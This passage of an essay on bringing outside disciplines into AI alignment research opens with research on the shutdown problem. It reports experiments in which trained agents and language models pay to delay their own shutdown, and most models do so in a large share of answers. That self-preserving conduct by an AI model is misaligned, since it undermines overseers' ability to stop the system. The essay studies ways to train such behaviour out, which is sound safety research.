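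For example, suppose an agent is summarising a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which would give its work a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, which would give it a score of 9. It could write a script that cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but the time this takes would lower the two scores to 1 and 7. Its average score would still rise from 5.10 to 5.50, so an agent that only wanted a high average would write the script. A neutral agent compares the scores for early and late shutdown separately, finds that the script lowers both, and doesn't write it.

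*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, but starts from a machine whose only aim is to satisfy a human's preferences.

### Objections from coherence

Many decision theorists think that a rational agent must have complete preferences because others can exploit gaps in its preferences. Suppose the agent is about to do a short run with 6 units. Someone offers to swap it for a long run with 7, and the agent may accept, since it has no preference between the two. Then someone offers to swap the long run for a short one with 5, and it may accept again. It would then have a short run with 5 units when it could have kept the one with 6.

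In 2023 Thornley and the philosopher Sami Petersen both replied that the agent can avoid this by remembering what it has turned down and never accepting anything worse. After giving up the short run with 6, it refuses the one with 5. This works, but by refusing, the agent reliably chooses a long run over a short one, which is what the designers were trying to prevent. Petersen has argued that such refusals need not eventually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. John Wentworth and David Lorell raised a related worry, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by committing in advance to trade one kind of gain for another, which in effect closes the gaps.

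So the argument from coherence identifies a way POST agents could change over a long series of decisions, but it doesn't show that they are impossible or foolish. The training experiments on language models have so far involved only one decision at a time.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids, where pressing a button delays shutdown. They wanted the agents to choose the length of each run at random and then collect as many coins as possible in that time. An agent plays the same grid many times, and its reward on the *i*th attempt is

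*λ*<sup>*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*

where *c* is the value of the coins it collected, *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, *n* is how often it has already chosen that length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *λ* is between 0 and 1. Suppose *λ* is 0.9, and in four attempts the agent has chosen the short run three times and the long run once. On the fifth attempt, it gets 0.9 times the usual reward for a short run and 1.11 times for a long one. It earns most by choosing the two equally often. The agents learned to do this and to collect coins effectively.

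*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks playing on unfamiliar grids and to language models. On the grids, Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by entropy, which is 1 if the agent chooses both lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Networks with ordinary training scored 0. Those trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 and also collected more of the coins available in the time they had chosen, 74% compared with 64% to 67%. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the random choices kept these networks from memorising the training grids.

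The language models answered multiple-choice questions about when to shut down and how well to do a task. None of the training questions involved probabilities. The researchers then tested the models on questions like the one about the legal case, in which a neutral agent would refuse to pay. These are the shares of answers that paid to make a later shutdown more likely, according to the October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*:

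| Model | Ordinary training | New reward | Ordinary training, small gain | New reward, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

In the last two columns, paying raised the average score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The new reward helped every model, but on the main test all four still paid in at least about two thirds of their answers.

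An earlier version reported that the average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for a smaller Qwen model and from 42% to 23% for a Llama model. Cullen and colleagues later found that the order of the options had partly produced these results. They repeated the experiments with mostly larger models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but the corrected ones are clearly less impressive.

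The new reward might have made the models more random, which would also pull a rate of 87% down towards 50%. Qwen and Granite fell below 50% when the gain was small, which randomness alone wouldn't cause. Gemma and gpt-oss stayed above 70%, so for them the best evidence comes from other questions, in which paying lowered even the average score. On those questions, models trained with the new reward paid in 3% to 8% of answers, compared with 2% to 6% after ordinary training. If they had become random in general, they would have paid much more often.

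Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much value. In one of the grids, the best short run collects coins worth 2 and the best long run collects coins worth 4. A neutral agent averages 3, while an agent that always delays shutdown gets 4. Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable, although with two equally likely lengths it can't exceed half of what the delaying agent gets. The researchers' measure of usefulness omits this loss, as they acknowledge, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

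### Why only one of the proposals has been tested

In a forum post on incomplete preferences, Thornley defined a preference as a reliable choice, which made his idea easy to test. An agent with a preference gap between two options sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, so a researcher can find gaps by counting choices. She can also see how long each run lasted, which makes the behaviour easy to reward. The theory predicts that an agent trained to choose lengths at random will also refuse to give anything up to delay shutdown, even though its training included no questions of that kind. This prediction could have failed completely, and the corrected experiments only partly confirmed it.

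Newcomb's problem would be easy to stage with a language model. A researcher could ask the model what it would do, fill the opaque box accordingly, and then ask a fresh copy the same question. Models that take one box would win more money, but this result wouldn't change Schwarz's mind, because he agrees that people who take one box usually end up richer.

The engineer's version of the question is more promising, because companies already run many copies of the same model, and each copy can often predict what the others will do. Researchers could test whether agents built on functional decision theory cooperate better with their copies than other agents do. They would first need to determine whether a copy with a little extra training still runs the same procedure, and the theory doesn't yet specify this. They could then predict how much extra training should make two copies stop treating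 each other's choices as their own, and check whether agents that follow this rule do better. These experiments wouldn't settle the argument about the bomb, because both sides already agree about what happens to someone who takes the left box.

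## Who should do the translating

Thornley put a philosopher's idea into a form that alignment researchers could test. Few authors do this for readers in another field, and when they don't, someone else has to spend months on it. People in alignment research disagree about who that should be.

### Newcomers or insiders

Many insiders expect newcomers to learn the field's arguments and then explain in its terms what their ideas add. John Wentworth (2022) gives a reason for this in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*. He guesses that about 75% of people who arrive from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI. He would rather pay newcomers to learn to find the flaws in their own plans than to pursue their first idea. He tried this in a training programme, where one exercise was to predict what he would say about a proposal. His "very tentative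 and subjective impression" is that the programme saved the typical participant about three years. One commenter estimated that the whole process takes about five years.

That is a lot to ask of a control engineer who already has a career and may have only one idea to offer. It may also train people out of noticing the field's mistakes. Radford Neal, a statistician, replied to Wentworth that the field might need someone to notice that a standard reason for dismissing an idea is wrong, and that people seldom notice this once they are used to hearing the reason from a mentor. Wentworth answered that he gives his students little feedback on their ideas so that they don't defer to him. Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, thought that alignment research had probably already suffered from too many people imagining what Eliezer Yudkowsky would say and then thinking in a crude version of his concepts.

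Roman Leventov, in *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*, wants alignment researchers to learn the other disciplines themselves instead. He lists dozens of relevant ones, from control theory to linguistics, and wishes LessWrong were more like the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre where experts from different fields discuss the same problems. He thinks shallow familiarity is not enough and nobody can master more than a handful of these disciplines, so each researcher should learn a few deeply and use them when reviewing other people's proposals.

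The history of AI debate supports him. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to make it easier for the judge to tell which was right. Their paper did not draw on the roughly twenty years of existing research on formal dialogue games, which specify when a participant may assert, challenge or concede a claim and what counts as winning. Other researchers have since used that work to make the debate proposal more precise.

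Leventov estimates that understanding one field deeply takes two to three years. By the time someone reached a third or fourth field, her knowledge of the first would be out of date, and he expects artificial general intelligence would arrive before she finished. The effort is more reasonable for a whole community. Thirty people could each spend three years on a different discipline, for a total of 90 person-years.

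People who learn a discipline from its papers may not learn which theories its insiders take seriously, so they could spend three years on one that most of the field ignores. Leventov lists control theory alongside a proposal that ordinary neural networks are a limiting case of "topological quantum" ones, and he admits that he understands some areas too little to name any theories in them.

### Specialist translators

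Nora Ammann regards translation as research in its own right. She co-founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), which, according to Foresight Institute's profile *Nora Ammann*, supports research on parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. Ammann calls the search for useful ideas in other fields "domain scanning". In the next step, "epistemic translation", the translator has to understand the idea, work out what it offers for the problem at hand, and put it into a form that researchers working on the problem can use.

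Ammann thinks such work can change which models people consider. An economist who studies growth may choose carefully between two models without noticing that both assume rational agents and an economy in equilibrium. Economists who borrowed from physics and psychology dropped those assumptions. Ammann sees formalisation as the main obstacle to moving an idea from a non-technical field to a technical one. A computer scientist may know that philosophers have argued about justice for centuries and still have nothing to put into a program.

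A good translator has to be fluent in two fields, and she might not be rewarded in either for explaining someone else's discovery. Her readers depend on her, because people who could check the original would not need the translation. The ambassadors that Collins and his colleagues describe create the same dependence. If a translator makes a mistake in a popular guide, hundreds of readers may repeat it. She can reduce the risk by asking a specialist in the original field to read her version before she publishes it.

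Leventov thinks PIBBSS spends too much effort on analogies with unrelated sciences and too little on fields that apply to AI directly, such as control theory and network theory, although he considers its philosophy very close to his own. He objects to its choice of ideas to translate, which doesn't count against having specialist translators.

### Publishing the problems

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), suggested in an October 2025 talk that alignment researchers should translate their own problems and let other fields bring the solutions. According to *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of the talk, alignment researchers should state their problems in the languages of the relevant disciplines and say what each formalisation captures and misses. Scientists like well-posed problems, and a mathematician can start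 on one without reading years of forum posts. Alignment research has so far taken only a few thousand person-years, mostly spent on a handful of approaches, so Irving thinks a few new ideas could make a large difference, as they did in cryptography.

A complexity theorist, for example, might model machine learning in a way that captures which tasks are feasible for a computer but not why common methods for training networks work so well in practice. Irving compares such simplifications to physicists' spherical cows and wants more of them, as long as someone checks whether the results hold for real networks.

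The choice of language can also hide an assumption about how hard alignment is. Irving describes two extreme possibilities. In "Adversaria", a capable AI system finds and exploits any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a safeguard has to survive the worst case. In "Basinland", training that starts close enough to good behaviour tends to move closer, and several partial solutions can add up to a full one. A cryptographer given the problem as a contest against an attacker will naturally work on Adversaria, while a physicist given it as a search for a stable region will work on Basinland. Irving says nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so the translator should tell both what their version assumes.

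Irving's approach requires insiders to know what their problem is, and he concedes that the field's core concepts are still fuzzy. Outsiders will solve the problem as written. If insiders gave economists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about proxy goals as an exercise with independent features, the economists might produce excellent results that cover only that case. Insiders could add a note on what the formalisation misses, which would help, but they can list only the omissions they have noticed.

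### Legible and oriented research

The right translator depends partly on what is keeping the research from being used. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* calls research legible if applied scientists can see why it is relevant to them, and oriented if the people doing it are aiming at AI safety.

| | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Legible and oriented | Much of mechanistic interpretability | None needed |
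| Oriented but not legible | Agent foundations | Translations and shorter explanations |
| Neither | Computational mechanics, before anyone applied it to neural networks | Scouts to find such work, and support for its specialists while they learn about safety |
| Legible but not oriented | Research on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights | Pose a safety question to the people doing it |

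The essay gives no example of the combination in the last row, so that row is an addition. Any machine-learning engineer can see why a better optimiser would be useful, but most people who design optimisers want faster training or better performance.

Specialists who don't know about safety research may never meet anyone who could use their work. The essay also warns that a specialist who learns about AI but not about its risks might just help make AI systems more capable. This is especially likely with work on optimisers, since a company could adopt a faster one immediately.

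Legibility depends on the reader. A decision theorist may find agent foundations easier to follow than mechanistic interpretability. Legibility is also separate from quality. Fredrickson and Losada's claim about the positivity ratio was simple enough to fit on a book cover, but the mathematics behind it was unsound.

### The Alignment Project

When Irving gave his talk, UK AISI was already trying this approach on a large scale through the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides the problems largely by discipline, with parts such as *Research Areas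 in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), and concentrates on areas that the institute thinks AI safety researchers underrate.

The fund also provided translators, but only after applicants had written a first proposal. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that the problem needs researchers "who may have never considered this topic before", and the fund gave shortlisted applicants four weeks with a "research sponsor" to improve their proposals. First proposals were due within six weeks of the launch, and an economist who was new to alignment would have had little more help with hers than a webinar and a chance to send in questions.

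UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen applications. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If all of it went to those 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

UK AISI names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields represented. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make the result of training easier to predict. They will also test whether a related change speeds up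 training and improves performance, so the project may improve capabilities as well as safety.

These figures show that many researchers will apply for money to work on alignment, but not whether any idea has crossed from one field to another. This is not surprising, because the institute announced the grants only in February 2026. At least one paper has already come out of the programme. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which the fund supported together with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), examines a training technique that OpenAI and Anthropic were already studying. It may be useful research, but it isn't evidence of translation from a distant discipline.

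UK AISI could learn more by following the 41 shortlisted applicants it rejected as well as the 60 it funded. After three years, it could count how many people in each group still worked on alignment and how often alignment researchers with no connection to them had used their results. The funded group should do better even if the grants had no effect, because reviewers chose it. The most informative comparison would therefore be between proposals just above and just below the funding cutoff.

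The future of the fund is unclear. In February 2026, the British government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open, and UK AISI expected this to happen that summer. By August, UK AISI had listed applications as closed on its web page *The Alignment Project* and described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", although it planned other academic grants. Such uncertainty probably discourages outsiders more than insiders, because an outsider who changes subject for one grant may have nowhere to apply for the next.

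Another British agency, ARIA, has funded mathematics from outside the field. Its *Funded projects* lists teams working on category theory, an abstract theory of mathematical structure, and on formal verification.

### Fellowships and places to publish

Fellowships pay outsiders to spend a few months among alignment researchers. PIBBSS has run one for people from fields such as physics, biology and philosophy. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran one for philosophers in 2023, and Thornley worked on the shutdown problem as one of its fellows. His paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, a respected journal, and other researchers later helped him turn his proposal into experiments. This example was chosen because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence about the typical fellow. Wentworth's estimate of three years saved is no stronger, because he judged his own students and had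 no comparison group.

These programmes mostly suit people who can leave their jobs for a while. About three years after Wentworth's post appeared, a self-described "relatively senior member of an outside discipline" commented that they wanted to work with alignment researchers but couldn't find a way to do so at their level. People in the field, they added, often said they valued diverse perspectives. They suggested reserving places at small workshops for senior people from other fields, starting with those who had already expressed interest. The commenter admitted that the advice was self-serving, and one person's experience can't show how common the problem is. But guests could attend without first mastering the field's vocabulary, and both sides would know afterwards whether to continue. If a guest turned out to be lost or bored, the organisers would have wasted only one place for a few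 days.

Outsiders also need somewhere to publish. A philosopher can send her work to a philosophy journal, whose referees will judge it as philosophy. Alignment theory has fewer venues, although the organisers of Iliad, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, have started publishing reviewed proceedings. Feakins and colleagues report that none of the research on alignment safety cases they list had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so quickly. An academic who needs reviewed publications for promotion therefore takes a risk by writing for this audience, even if she translates well.

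### What researchers say stops them

The best recent evidence on barriers between methods comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which examines why researchers in AI safety and ethics so rarely run studies with human participants. The team surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and interviewed 17 of them.

Some barriers involved language and taste. One technical researcher suggested that safety researchers might like work on human–computer interaction better if its authors changed the terminology and the stated motivation. A student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that mattered to her while making her thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another feared that if she ran human studies, colleagues in her theoretical group would think she was only there because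 she was a woman.

But respondents rated practical barriers higher. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time scored 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while uncertainty about methods scored 1.6. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, and another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. A translator can explain to an alignment team why it should test an idea on people, but the team may still choose the cheaper computational paper.

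For serious risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues rated human methods about 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers also preferred human methods, but their estimated preference was 0.32 points smaller, at about 0.42. This supports a milder claim than the paper's conclusion that technical researchers tend to undervalue human methods. Technical researchers also reported less collaboration across disciplines. People hostile to human research were probably less likely to take part, so the real gap between the two groups may be larger.

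The interviews also suggest a problem with asking newcomers to write in alignment's terms. If reviewers reward alignment vocabulary, people will learn to use it. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add human participants to a study for show, without the care needed to learn anything from them. A control theorist could similarly add a paragraph about deceptive AI to an old proof and present it as alignment research.

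Irving's approach has a related weakness, because the disciplinary language a funder uses to describe its problems influences who applies. Bo and colleagues argue that technical wording discourages people from proposing human research, and give the Alignment Project as an example. The criticism is only partly fair, since the fund invited cognitive scientists and supported some. The fund could test this effect by publishing the same problem in two versions, one for computer scientists and one for psychologists, and comparing the proposals.

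### Labels for what nobody has proved

Whoever does the translating, readers need to know how much of the result they can rely on. Mathematicians argued about this in the 1990s, when theoretical physicists were sending them claims without proofs, such as the numbers of curves on the quintic. In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn welcomed the ideas but worried that if mathematicians treated them as finished, later authors might build on false results. They also worried that if the person who guessed a theorem got all the credit, nobody would have much reason to do the hard work of proving it.

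They therefore proposed that authors label speculative mathematics. An author without a proof should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and call her reasoning a "supporting argument". They also proposed that much of the credit be reserved for whoever supplied the proof.

Michael Atiyah, a mathematician who had done much to bring geometers and physicists together, agreed that people should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments. But he disliked the proposal's authoritarian tone and thought that such a tidy view of mathematics would condemn the field to "an arthritic old age". He wanted mathematicians to explore new ideas even though they are often dubious at first.

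Jaffe and Quinn had criticised William Thurston for announcing a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a complete proof. His more fundamental objection, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), was that mathematicians are trying to help people understand mathematics, and that proofs are only part of this. Early in his career, he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other people then left the subject, partly because his papers gave them results without the way of thinking behind them. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his ideas, and a community grew that could develop them.

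Labels would therefore not replace translators, but they would tell a translator's readers which parts to check. LessWrong authors already use a loose version. Wentworth's post about newcomers, for instance, opens with an "epistemic status" line that describes it as "highly subjective and tentative personal impressions". Such a line reports how confident the author feels about the whole post. Jaffe and Quinn wanted a label on each claim, and alignment research would need labels for definitions and assumptions too, since a valid proof can still be about the wrong thing. For Conant and Ashby's theorem, they might look like this:

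| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The simplest of the best regulators takes exactly one action in each state of the system | Proved |
| Such a regulator is a model of the system | True by definition |
| The regulator sees the system's state perfectly | Assumed |
| A capable AI agent contains a model of its surroundings | Conjecture; doesn't follow from the theorem |

This table would take a minute to read, and it would have made the paper much harder to misuse. The label for an experimental claim would state the test conditions. For example, Thornley's proposal might be labelled "tested on language models making one decision at a time".

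Atiyah's worry applies here too. If a forum or funder treated the label "conjecture" as a reason to reject a paper, authors would either hide their guesses or stop offering them, and a young field needs guesses. Authors are also poor judges of how well their definitions fit another subject. A journal could ask a specialist from each field to confirm or dispute the labels, and print the specialists' names beside them. This would give translators some credit, as Jaffe and Quinn wanted for people who complete a proof.
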